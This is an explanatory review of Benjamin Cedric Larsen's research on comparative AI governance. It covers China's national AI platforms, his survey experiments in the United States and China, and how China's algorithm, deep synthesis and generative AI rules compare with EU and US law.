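# Benjamin Cedric Larsen on China's AI regulation and comparative AI governance

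## Larsen's career and the questions he studies

Benjamin Cedric Larsen is a researcher who compares how governments promote and regulate artificial intelligence (AI), especially in China and the United States. He earned his doctorate from Copenhagen Business School in 2022 and has led AI projects at the World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based organization that convenes companies, governments and researchers. He has also written on AI law for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. His field, comparative AI governance, is the study of why countries handle the same technology differently and how this affects companies and citizens. China is central to the field. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation, and within five years it had issued binding rules for some of the algorithms that Chinese internet companies use.

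### Copenhagen, Beijing, Stanford and the World Economic Forum

Larsen trained in Denmark and China, where he studied public management at master's level for a dual degree from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Copenhagen Business School, according to *Benjamin Cedric Larsen*, his profile at Stanford University's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center. Before his doctorate, he worked in China for the Danish Foreign Ministry and in the technology industry. The center lists his industry employers as "NJU Electronics / JD AI"; JD AI is the AI business of the online retailer JD.com. *Benjamin Larsen*, a profile from his doctoral years by the think tank New America, lists the same employers. Neither profile gives job titles or dates for these positions.

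Larsen (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reports 24 months of doctoral fieldwork, half in China and half in the United States. He visited companies and interviewed people there, including at JD.com, so some of his informants worked for the group that had once employed him. His supervisors included Ari Kokko and Nis Høyrup Christensen at Copenhagen Business School and Yu Jiang at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The China scholar Jean Oi invited him to the Shorenstein center, where he was a visiting student researcher from March 2019 to March 2020.

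The dissertation consists of a long introductory essay and four research articles, which Larsen connects with his own framework. He is the only listed author of two of the articles, and the other two are survey studies with co-authors. He wrote the American study with Yong Suk Lee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Michael Webb, and the Chinese study with Lee and Jingxin Wu.

His title at the Forum has changed several times. Brookings, where he is a guest author, lists him on an undated author page, *Benjamin Cedric Larsen*, as AI and Machine Learning Project Lead at the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco. He was Lead, Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, in December 2024, when Larsen and Li published *AI agents can empower human potential while navigating risks* (2024). A year later, Larsen signed *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation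 and governance* (2025) as Initiatives Lead, AI Systems and Safety, at the Centre for AI Excellence. Both articles concern AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal with limited human direction, and neither discusses China.

It is unconfirmed whether Larsen still works at the World Economic Forum as of December 2026, though no notice of a departure has surfaced. On March 11, 2026, the technology services company Cognizant introduced him as the Forum's Lead for AI Safety in *When AI Agents Make the Call* (2026). An undated list of contributors on the Forum's Japanese site, *アジェンダ寄稿者*, gives the same title as in December 2025.

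### What he means by AI governance

Larsen uses "AI governance" to mean the combination of AI innovation, adoption and regulation, which includes research grants as well as fines for misusing personal data. In policy debates, the term often refers more narrowly to laws, ethics codes and safety checks.

He sorts the subject into three levels. At the technical level, standards, audits and human oversight shape how people build AI systems. The organizational level concerns adoption, and here Larsen concentrates on innovation platforms, the collections of cloud services, software and data on which other companies build their own products. Whoever runs such a platform governs it by deciding which tools outside developers get and what rules they must follow. The institutional level covers the spread of AI through society, where laws, certification and public norms all matter. For example, the public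 may reject a facial recognition system even if its engineers are satisfied with its accuracy.

Larsen studies policies that promote AI together with policies that restrain it because AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that spreads through nearly every industry. Governments want the growth it can bring, but they also face its externalities, meaning harms to third parties, such as job applicants whom a biased hiring algorithm screens out. Both kinds of policy affect the same companies at the same time, and economists disagree about how they interact. Larsen cites George Stigler's theory that industries tend to capture their regulators and contrasts it with Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde's hypothesis that regulation can push firms to innovate. The disagreement is about how companies respond, so reading the statutes alone would not settle it.

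Larsen's definition of governance is broad enough to include subsidies, company ethics codes and binding law, so a claim that one country governs AI "more" than another means little unless the speaker specifies which of these they mean. A government can promote AI heavily while barely restraining it. The definition is most useful where promotion and restraint overlap, as they do in China.

### Why China and the United States

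Larsen says he chose these two countries because they lead in AI research and are home to the largest technology platforms, whose tools and practices other countries adopt. He also cites the sharp differences between their political and economic systems. He acknowledges that the European Union is a frontrunner in writing rules, but it has none of the largest AI platforms, and the dissertation mostly leaves it aside. His later Brookings articles add European law to the comparison.

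Rivalry is another reason. Larsen describes a technological decoupling, the deliberate separation of previously connected supply chains and digital systems. The United States placed Chinese AI companies on its entity list, which restricts their access to American technology, and in September 2020 China's Ministry of Commerce published rules for a list of its own. Such measures reflect a concern with digital sovereignty, a state's control over its data and over the hardware and software it depends on. Larsen thinks treating AI as a zero-sum contest is a mistake. He fears that competing governments will neglect safeguards and end up with incompatible rules and systems. These views, from 2022, were partly a forecast and partly a judgment about what governments should want, and are separate from his empirical results.

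Four narrower questions organize the dissertation:

- How does regulation, or even the prospect of it, change what American companies do and how their managers think about ethical problems?
- How do AI technologies gain or lose social acceptance, with examples from the United States?
- By what means can the Chinese government influence the tools and rules of AI platforms that private companies run?
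- Does competition with the United States change how willing people in China are to share personal data?

Larsen asks only Americans about managers and regulation, and he examines state influence over platforms only in China. Because the comparison is not matched, his findings can show how governance works in each place but not whether a Chinese manager would react to a new AI law as an American one does.

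### The Chinese state as promoter and regulator

Larsen traces Chinese state support for AI to 1986, when national research programs began to fund the field, and notes that the voice-recognition company iFlytek received state money in the early 2000s. The turning point came in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called for China's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025. By 2030 the country was to be the primary center of AI innovation, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $158 billion at the rate Larsen uses) and related industries worth ten times as much. Besides promoting AI, the plan covered laws, ethical norms and security, and included the aim of leading the global governance of AI.

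Two ministries did much of the promoting. In November 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees research policy, chose four companies to build national open innovation platforms that would offer AI tools and data to other firms. By August 2019 there were fifteen platforms, and the companies chosen to build them became known as the national AI team. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for industrial policy, issued a three-year action plan in December 2017 for AI in manufacturing and the wider economy. A year later it named priority products, including connected cars, drones and chips for neural networks.

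The main regulator for AI online is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet authority, which Larsen's dissertation misnames the "Cybersecurity Administration". On December 31, 2021 it adopted rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects or ranks what a user sees online. Its work overlaps with that of the science and industry ministries. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other state and Party bodies, including both ministries, published a three-year roadmap for supervising online algorithms. (Larsen counts nine co-regulators, but one of them, the "State Internet Information Office", is the CAC under another English name.) The science ministry also issued ethics guidelines in 2021, and a research academy under the industry ministry began to certify facial recognition systems as trustworthy.

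So the ministry that picks companies for special roles may also help to set the standards those companies must meet. This could produce workable rules, because the officials know the industry, but it could also make the officials reluctant to discipline firms whose success they have sponsored. The State Council leaned toward cooperation in 2019, when it advised that supervision of online platforms should leave room for new business models and that regulators should work out how to supervise them with the leading platform operators. Someone who looked at only the CAC's rules or only the 2017 plan would miss this, but Larsen's definition is wide enough that he has to look at both.

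Larsen describes Chinese AI policy as a coherent set of strategies that the State Council passes down, but he also shows local governments adapting them, so "the state" is a simplification. Beijing, with its universities, favors basic research, while Guangdong concentrates on manufacturing and robotics. Provincial leaders usually win promotion through economic performance, which gives them a reason to embrace the national plan and perhaps less reason to enforce restrictions that slow local companies.

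### Horizontal and vertical regulation

Governments can regulate AI horizontally, with a single law covering many uses and sectors, or vertically, with separate rules for particular technologies or uses. The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of horizontal regulation, since it applies to both hiring software and medical devices. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on March 1, 2022, are an example of vertical regulation.

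In his dissertation, Larsen contrasts horizontal regulation with "sector-specific" regulation, and gives the American road-safety agency's work on self-driving vehicles as an example of the latter. "Vertical" is a broader term because it also covers rules for a single technology used in several sectors, such as China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which apply to social media, online shops and food delivery apps.

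A horizontal law must use terms general enough to fit very different products, so companies may struggle to tell what it requires of them. Vertical rules can be more precise, and a regulator can issue them one at a time as problems appear, but they may overlap or fail to cover a new technology. Neither label describes a whole country well. Larsen puts data protection laws in a category of their own, and China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, governs automated decisions in many industries.

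### Four kinds of evidence

Larsen bases his claims on interviews, documents, survey experiments, comparisons of legal texts, and reports written with many contributors. These kinds of evidence differ considerably in what they can support.

Interviews and policy documents are suited to finding out how something works, especially when it is new. A manager can describe what the company gained from a government designation and what officials expected in return. But a manager knows the officials' motives only secondhand, and Larsen could not get direct access to the policymakers responsible for China's national AI platforms. Published plans fill part of the gap by showing what a ministry announced, though this may differ from what it later did.

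A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different information and compares their answers. In Larsen's experiments, participants read a short text in the style of a news article. Because chance alone decides who reads which text, a difference between groups that is larger than chance would produce is good evidence that the text caused it. These experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect in his work, but they measure stated intentions. A manager who reports less interest in adopting AI after reading about regulation may adopt it anyway. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, which could bias their answers. In response, Larsen cites earlier studies in which stated intentions often went together with later behavior and the bias from such guessing was modest. His participants came through commercial online survey firms, so the effects may differ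 in size among managers or citizens in general.

Comparing legal texts requires no sample. It can show whom a law binds, what it requires and where two countries' requirements conflict, and anyone with the texts can check the result. It shows less about enforcement. For example, the CAC's rules require companies to promote "positive energy" online, but the wording alone gives little idea of what an inspector would accept.

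The World Economic Forum's reports draw on people who build and use AI systems, and can record practices that have not yet reached academic journals. For *AI Agents in Action* (2026), its playbook on adopting AI agents, the Forum worked with the consulting firm Capgemini and used working group meetings, workshops and interviews. Such a report is good evidence of what its contributors were willing to publish together. It is weak evidence that the advice works, unless someone has tested it, and even weaker evidence of any one participant's opinions. The Forum attributes the playbook's conclusions to a collaborative process and adds that they do not necessarily represent its own views. Larsen's December 2025 article carries a notice that the views are the author's alone, although most of it summarizes an earlier report from the same working group.

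## Field research and survey experiments in China and the United States

Larsen's 2022 dissertation draws on 16 interviews, 4,391 survey responses and more than 2,000 archival records, but no single finding is based on all three. The third article, on China's national open innovation platforms, uses the interviews. The survey responses come from two experiments, one with 1,245 American managers and one with 3,146 Chinese internet users.

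### How a company joins the national AI team

Larsen explained the procedure in *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), an article for DigiChina, then a New America project. A company applies to the Ministry of Science and Technology and names the area of AI it will open to other firms. The ministry then assembles a team of experts to judge the company's technical ability and the likely results of its platform. The original four companies were Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime followed in 2018 for computer vision, and the companies that joined in 2019 included Huawei, JD.com and Xiaomi.

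In exchange for the title, a company must carry out research, work with other organizations in its field, share data and open-source software, and support small and medium-sized businesses. It also sends the ministry a progress report every year.

Outside developers can build and train neural networks with ready-made code from deep learning frameworks such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. A director at the online retailer Vipshop told Larsen that this lets small firms concentrate on their own applications instead of starting from zero. A start-up founder was more wary and said that some young companies felt threatened by the large platforms.

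The government helps the companies put their technology to use. Baidu gets places to test self-driving cars, Alibaba gets access to city infrastructure, and iFlytek works with the Shanghai courts on Project 206, a case-handling system. Larsen wrote in the DigiChina article that the program was less about privileged access for a few companies than about letting more firms take part. His own examples make this hard to accept fully, since few start-ups could expect a city to open its courts or surveillance cameras to them. But a company can work with local governments without a national title. The ride-hailing company DiDi did so, and combined its data with that of public transport systems.

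Companies must share data, but no official rule specifies how much or in what form, and an Alibaba developer told Larsen that companies share data once it benefits them. The companies also had commercial reasons to release software, because free tools attract developers who may then use their other services. Larsen thought in 2019 that such platforms would probably have appeared without central planning, so it is unclear how much more the companies share because of the program.

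### How officials influence a platform's tools and rules

A platform's boundary resources are its tools and rules for outside developers, such as programming interfaces and license terms. Earlier studies mostly examined companies' own decisions about these resources. Larsen asks how a government can change them and sorts the methods he found in China into nine types.

| Type of method | Chinese example | How it affects the platform |
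|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Officials encourage companies and universities to do research together | Indirectly, through the researchers around the platform |
| Communication | The title of national platform | Indirectly, by signaling official support for open-source AI |
| Contract | Annual progress reports | Directly, by letting officials see what each company opens up |
| Interoperability | The Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system | Directly, by limiting access to foreign data and software |
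| Software | Legal virtual private networks (VPNs), connections that bypass the firewall | Directly, by restoring access for some companies |
| Infrastructure | Official support for Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code | Both, by giving platforms and small firms a domestic source of code |
| Organization | Systems that companies and public agencies build together | Directly, because the partners negotiate who controls what |
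| Data | Selective access to government data | Both, by adding to what companies already hold |
| Procurement | Local government contracts | Directly, by bringing in customers and public data |

Some of these methods work against each other. The Alibaba developer said that downloading a large dataset from an American or European university through the firewall could take weeks, and that most large companies had a special legal VPN. The state thus hinders the whole industry and partly relieves big firms, although one purpose of the program is to help small ones. Larsen notes that researchers know little about the effect on companies without such a VPN.

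Larsen lists nine types of possible influence but does not measure their strength. Several, including the firewall and procurement, also affect companies that hold no national title.

### Tencent's medical imaging platform

Larsen's most detailed example is Miying, Tencent's medical imaging platform. Tencent worked with Shenzhen's health planning commission to build a health care data system. Through a partnership with a Shenzhen hospital center, AI can remotely screen residents' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes.

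Larsen describes the arrangement as a loop. Public partners give Tencent data and a place to use its system. Tencent improves the system and can then release data and tools on its national platform, where smaller companies build on them. The partners can develop common technical standards in the process.

One obstacle was the lack of a shared medical vocabulary. The co-founder of an AI technology center told Larsen that large medical knowledge bases, such as the Unified Medical Language System, still needed adapting to China. The government, the medical system and researchers would first have to agree on how to adapt them.

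The step from hospital use back to open tools is the least certain part of the loop. Larsen says it may happen, but he names no dataset that Tencent released this way. Although he interviewed a Tencent developer for 51 minutes, he quotes nobody from the company in the article. He relies mainly on Tencent's website and the technology center's co-founder for this case.

The other interviews have similar limits. Larsen conducted them in English in 2018 and 2019, for a total of about sixteen and a half hours across fourteen organizations. Five of these ran national platforms, but he quotes only the Alibaba developer from those five. They show that companies deal with the government in these ways, but Larsen did not interview the officials in charge, so the interviews are weak evidence of what the officials wanted or how typical each arrangement was.

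### State stakes and board seats

In one sentence, Larsen says that private technology companies must sometimes reserve board seats for members of the Communist Party. He presents this as a method unique to China. A board seat would let officials influence a company's decisions from the inside.

Larsen's source is an August 2021 Reuters report about state stakes in domestic units of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and of the social network Weibo. The state also took a board seat at the ByteDance unit. Buying a stake and gaining a seat differs from requiring companies to reserve seats for Party members. Larsen does not discuss the stakes or say what the state's director could do on ByteDance's board, so his account does not show how much control a minority stake brings.

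In the same passage he mentions China's 2021 ban on for-profit school tutoring. The ban hurt TAL Education, a tutoring firm that the science ministry had chosen two years earlier to build the national platform for smart education. Larsen does not make the connection, but TAL's case is evidence against the idea that a national title protects a company from regulators.

### The part that companies and society play

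Larsen argues in his study of platforms that companies play a large part in setting the rules. Xuechen Chen of Northeastern University London and Lu Xu of Lancaster University make a related argument about AI safeguards in a more recent study in *Computer Law & Security Review*. They find that regulators, companies and social actors all shape these safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads, but firms such as ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek also influence the safeguards through self-regulation and commercial strategy. Consumer expectations and cultural norms give companies further reasons to moderate content, especially as they expand abroad.

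Both accounts reject the view that companies simply carry out Beijing's orders. Chen and Xu give society a larger role than Larsen does. In the dissertation's fourth article, Larsen and his co-authors say that civil society's limited role makes government data collection harder to resist. They also report that Chinese citizens have gone to court over facial recognition and that new laws restrain companies' use of data much more than the state's. Public pressure may therefore constrain companies but have little effect on government surveillance, which would make the two studies compatible.

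It is hard to tell how independent the companies are, because a firm that removes vulgar material would look the same whether it was following the law, pleasing its customers or both. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* emphasizes the state, but it describes the kind of governance that China promotes internationally, and a government can argue for state control abroad while still bargaining with companies at home.

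Larsen's second article is about public acceptance of AI in the United States. It finds that acceptance depends on the digital systems behind a technology and the laws, standards and organizations around it.

### American managers and the prospect of regulation

For the first article, Larsen and his three co-authors began recruiting managers in August 2019 through the online survey company SurveyMonkey. They received 2,610 responses and kept 1,245 after removing non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and respondents who said they had not paid full attention or who finished implausibly fast. The managers worked in health care, retail and wholesale, or the automotive and transport industries.

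The researchers randomly divided the managers into five groups of roughly equal size. The control group read about the spread of AI and some of the concerns it raises, with no mention of regulation. Each of the other groups read about one kind of regulation as well:

- **A general AI law:** the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large firms to assess their AI systems and disclose how they use them.
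- **Rules for the manager's industry:** the approach of the Food and Drug Administration, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration or the Federal Trade Commission.
- **Existing law:** rules that already apply to AI, including tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm.
- **Data privacy law:** the California Consumer Privacy Act.

The managers then estimated how many business processes they would use AI in over the following year, on a scale up to ten. The average was 3.4. They also rated the importance of five ethical issues from 1 to 5 and divided an AI budget among six kinds of spending.

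All four texts about regulation reduced the managers' intention to adopt AI and increased the importance they gave to safety. The texts also raised their concern about privacy, bias and transparency, though the effects varied by issue and industry. Managers shifted money toward AI strategy, which included assessing ethical effects, and away from training employees and buying AI software. The trade-off between ethics and adoption was sharper in smaller firms.

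Managers who read about existing law also became less inclined to adopt AI, even though their companies already had those obligations. Being reminded of legal risk seems to have been enough. The experiment therefore measures the effect of drawing managers' attention to regulation, while a real law would also bring compliance costs, inspections and legal advice.

The average result for the industry texts is harder to interpret because it combines a strict approach with a permissive one. Managers in health care read that the Food and Drug Administration would review AI products before companies could sell them. Managers in the automotive industry read that their regulator preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove unnecessary barriers.

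In the dissertation's summary, Larsen says that his work documents the "essential role" of regulation in fostering more ethical AI. That is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because the managers gave ethics more weight in a survey that took about seven minutes, and nobody checked whether their companies later built safer or fairer systems. The budget shares also had to add up to 100 percent, so a larger share for strategy shows a change in priorities, but the company could still spend less on it if the whole budget shrank.

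### US–China rivalry and personal data

In the fourth article, Larsen, Lee and Wu study whether rivalry with the United States makes people in China more willing to share personal data. The survey company Qualtrics began collecting responses in October 2021. The researchers sought a representative sample of internet users, and about 70 percent of the 3,146 respondents they kept had at least a college education.

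Every participant first read about companies that misused personal data and about the Chinese authorities' campaign against them. Each person was then randomly assigned one of four further texts. The 891 people in the control group read a neutral description of information technology. Another 789 read about competition with the United States in AI, including China's lead in journal citations and its lower investment. Another 683 read about American sanctions on Chinese companies and Huawei's loss of Google's Android system. The remaining 783 read about how Chinese authorities collect data through facial recognition cameras and other systems, sometimes without people's knowledge or consent.

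Participants then rated their willingness to share seven kinds of data, from facial images to financial records. The researchers combined the answers into an index for each possible recipient. The table gives the change in each index relative to the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Text | Sharing with companies | Sharing with the central government | Sharing with local government |
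|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition with the United States | 0.108*** | 0.057 | 0.071* |
| American sanctions | 0.101** | 0.089** | 0.064 |
| Chinese government data collection | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

*One, two and three asterisks mark statistical significance at the 10, 5 and 1 percent levels.*

An effect of 0.108 is small and would move someone at the median to about the 54th percentile. The results for companies are the most convincing, since both texts about the United States produced similar increases. The weaker results deserve more caution because the study makes many comparisons, and some will be significant at the 10 percent level by chance.

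Larsen, Lee and Wu attribute the increases to nationalism. But people given the text on competition read that companies' ability to collect consumer data had helped Chinese AI develop, and some may have responded to that information without feeling any more patriotic. The sanctions text, as the article describes it, did not include that claim and had almost the same effect, which supports the nationalist explanation. However, people who already held strong nationalist views did not respond differently in their willingness to share data.

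The researchers also asked how much money people would want for their facial image. About 38 percent were willing to sell it to a company and 64 percent to the central government. Those who were willing wanted an average of 23,025 yuan from a company and 2,627 yuan from the government. A few demands, as high as 10 million yuan, inflate these averages. Reading about competition appeared to lower the price for companies by 65,544 yuan, far more than the average price. A calculation that reduces the influence of extreme answers gives a fall of about 25 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level.

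The sanctions text raised people's stated willingness to share biological and facial data with the central government but reduced the proportion willing to sell the government a facial image by 3.8 percentage points. Both results are weak, and payment may have changed how people understood the question.

According to the article, the effects came mainly from men. The results for sharing with local government are consistent with this, since the text on competition raised men's willingness by about 0.15 standard deviations and barely changed women's. But willingness to share with companies rose almost as much among women (about 0.10) as among men (about 0.12), which does not fit the article's claim.

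Larsen and his co-authors suggest that nationalist messages could help the government build support for surveillance, though their most direct evidence provides little support for this. None of the texts changed people's approval of government data use for catching criminals, identifying people with different political views or controlling an epidemic. But approval was already high, at 3.1 to 3.4 on a four-point scale, so it had limited room to rise.

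Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticize the government. Respondents rated their trust in the central government at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for private companies, and caution could account for part of that gap. Random assignment should spread cautious people evenly across the groups, so caution should distort the comparisons between texts less than the ratings themselves. But it could still hide a real effect, particularly among people who were asked whether they trusted the authorities with their data just after reading about government surveillance.

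## How he compares China's AI rules with European and American law

Larsen's main comparison of the three legal systems is an article for Brookings, *The geopolitics of AI and the rise of digital sovereignty* (2022). He works from laws, official statements and news reports, with no new interviews or surveys. He calls the European approach "holistic", the American one "light-touch" and the Chinese one "budding", and argues that the differences between them are helping to split the digital world.

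### A video app under China's recommendation rules

Larsen's main Chinese example is the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which he describes as the first of their kind in the world. He says the rules give users new rights and make it clearer where platforms use such algorithms. They also require companies to promote "positive" content that follows the Communist Party's line.

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is a full English translation of the Chinese rules. A company that launches a short-video app that could sway public opinion, for example, has ten working days to file details of its service, the type of algorithm it uses and its own assessment of that algorithm. Once the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the app must display. The company must also carry out a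 security assessment.

The company must tell users that an algorithm recommends their clips, and explain what the algorithm is for and roughly how it works. It must let them switch recommendations off or receive ones that ignore their personal characteristics. Users can also delete the tags the app uses to target them, such as "football fan".

Larsen describes this last right as the ability to "delete user data", which is too broad, because deleting a tag does not necessarily delete the viewing history behind it. The source he cites, China Briefing's *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, also refers to tags. The Personal Information Protection Law separately lets people have personal information deleted in certain circumstances.

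The opt-out was not entirely new either. A 2021 commentary in the Taipei Times noted that the same privacy law already required platforms to let users decline personalized content. But the 2022 rules seem to have changed what companies did. A Chinese commentary from that year, *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, describes off switches that its author found and tested on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao.

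The content duties are less precise. The company must remove unlawful clips, keep records and report them to the authorities. It must also "vigorously" present material that fits mainstream values on its opening screen, in its lists of popular topics and in pop-up windows. Yet it may not use algorithms to hide information, manipulate topic lists or influence public opinion. If an employee moves a patriotic clip up the list, one official could see compliance and another a violation. This supports Larsen's complaint that officials can interpret the rules arbitrarily, though he gives no example of a company harmed by this.

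Officials can warn a company that breaches the user-rights articles and order it to correct the breach. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the app and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,600 to $16,000 at the 2022 exchange rate). The rules set no fine for failing to promote approved content, or "mainstream values," so officials must turn to other laws, and a company cannot tell from these rules what penalty it would face.

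Larsen adds that platforms must control political activism, extravagance and excessive interest in celebrities. The rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption, but they mention neither celebrities nor activism. Officials could apply the general wording to both, so his list is better read as a prediction about enforcement than as a summary of the law.

### The same app in Europe and the United States

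The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when Larsen wrote. It came into force in August 2024 and kept the basic structure he described, in which riskier uses of AI carry stricter duties.

| Level of risk | Larsen's examples | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; real-time facial recognition in public spaces | A ban, with some exceptions for police use of facial recognition |
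| High | Hiring; credit applications | Assessment against the Act's requirements, and continuing oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Little or none | Video games; spam filters | No new duties |

Most of the obligations in the EU AI Act fall on developers. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and technical documentation. The Act also applies to foreign systems if people use their output in the EU.

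An ordinary video feed does not fit Larsen's examples of banned or high-risk uses. The closer European counterpart to China's rules is the Digital Services Act, which Larsen also describes. Under that law, platforms must explain why they recommend something and, in some cases, let users opt out of recommendations based on profiling. The largest platforms must also reduce risks such as election manipulation and undergo independent audits. European and Chinese users of the app would therefore have similar controls over recommendations. The main difference is in what the laws require platforms to do about content. Europe requires them to act against illegal material while protecting free expression, and has no equivalent of the Chinese duty to spread "positive energy".

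In the United States, the company would have far more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, and Larsen finds little oversight of the algorithms that rank those posts. Texas and Florida had passed laws to stop platforms from "censoring" users, while the platforms argued that their ranking decisions were constitutionally protected speech. So an American state might punish the company for removing a clip that Chinese officials would require it to remove.

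Larsen attributes the American approach to a belief that companies should stay in control of the industry's development. Congress had passed no general privacy law, and only five states had comprehensive ones. New York City required bias audits of automated hiring tools, and cities including San Francisco and Boston banned government use of facial recognition. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, the general AI bill from Larsen's experiment with managers, had passed neither house of Congress. Larsen thought its passage would bring American law closer to Europe's. Without it, he found the EU and China more alike in one respect, since both were more willing than the United States to regulate.

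### What China added for synthetic media and generative AI

The Brookings article does not cover China's next two sets of rules. Suppose the video app adds a face-swapping filter. Under the central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, the company must verify users' identities, for instance through their phone numbers. It must remind anyone who edits another person's face or voice to get that person's consent. It must also add a technical marker that does not interfere with use, and a conspicuous label if the clip might mislead the public. Nobody may remove or hide either one.

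If the app then offers a chatbot, it also comes under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The company must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination and uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research and development that has not reached the public. They also encourage innovation and call for equal emphasis on development and security.

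Each set of rules builds on the earlier ones. The generative AI measures take their labeling duty from the deep synthesis rules and their filing procedure from the recommendation rules. In 2025 regulators added detailed measures on labeling AI-generated content, which took effect on September 1, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*. These measures apply to companies already covered by the three earlier rules, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley (2025).

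Specialists disagree about how much China's rules protect the public. Matt Sheehan, writing for the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2023), says information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules, but that they also contain many other provisions. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the generative AI measures and local AI laws offer the public little protection. She thinks they do more to help the industry, by signaling the government's support and coordinating those involved. Larsen is more positive about the privacy law, which he says gives consumers rights and increases trust in the digital economy. He and Zhang are judging different laws, but the small fines in the recommendation rules are a reason to take her doubts seriously.

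### The "vertical" label and the role of Beijing

In the Brookings article, Larsen calls the EU's AI Act "horizontal" but gives the Chinese rules no matching label. Many writers call China's approach "vertical". Matt O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan used the word in a comparison of China and Europe for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and it still appeared in an interview on Chinese AI policy published in July 2026 (Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe, 2026).

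The "vertical" label still fits most of China's system. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a framework with no single AI law, which now also covers AI ethics and "anthropomorphic" services, meaning AI that imitates human personality or conversation. But the system has a horizontal element, because amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added provisions on AI and extended the law's reach abroad (Kurtz and Krawiecka, *Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

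Larsen also says that Chinese AI legislation relies heavily on guidance from the central government. In a second paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Sheehan disputes the popular version of this idea, that the rules came from top-down orders by Party leaders. He traces many of the ideas in the rules to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. The two accounts can both be true if leaders set the aims and others work out the content. Larsen's interviews with companies also suggest this, and the Brookings article makes the process look more centralized than his fieldwork does.

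### How mistrust could divide the digital world

Larsen argues that mistrust between governments reinforces itself. A government that fears losing access to foreign chips or software tries to make its own. Its rivals see this as a threat and restrict more technology, which confirms the original fear.

He illustrates the American side with a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. The commission recommended "choke points" to limit China's access to semiconductors. In August 2022 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Huawei's phone sales abroad had already collapsed after the company lost Google's Android system, and it put more effort into its own operating system, HarmonyOS.

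China was meanwhile reducing its dependence on foreign products. In May 2022 the government ordered central agencies and state-supported companies to replace foreign computers within two years. Larsen also writes that Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing had trained several people who later led AI work at Chinese companies, but that growing mistrust made such research cooperation harder.

His own chronology weakens part of the argument. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the Nvidia ban, so American controls cannot have started the drive for self-sufficiency. They may still have strengthened it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) that China responded to controls on chipmaking equipment by investing more in its own supercomputers and models, and that it has supported Huawei's Ascend chips as a replacement for Nvidia's.

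Larsen treats data storage as another part of digital sovereignty and says that the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies operating in China to keep their data there. But Article 40 imposes this duty only on operators of critical infrastructure and on companies that handle more personal information than the regulator's threshold. Even they can send data abroad after a security assessment, and other companies have easier routes, such as a standard contract with the foreign recipient. Officials issued guidance on these contracts in 2023, and China had relaxed its transfer rules by April 2024, according to notices listed beside Allen & Overy's *China brings into force Regulations on the Administration of Deep Synthesis*.

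Digital sovereignty may also have causes other than mistrust between states. In *Digital Disintegration*, Stephen Weymouth of Georgetown University emphasizes governments' efforts to contain the power that technology companies gain from running digital infrastructure. His explanation fits Europe better than a spiral of US–China mistrust does. Larsen himself says that the EU wrote its digital laws partly to help European companies compete with large American ones.

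### Whether America and Europe share a human rights approach

Larsen begins the Brookings article with the first summit of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, in September 2021, where the two sides condemned AI that violates human rights. He argues that they agree on this principle even though the United States relies on self-regulation and the EU on comprehensive law. He thought an alliance of democracies was forming around this principle.

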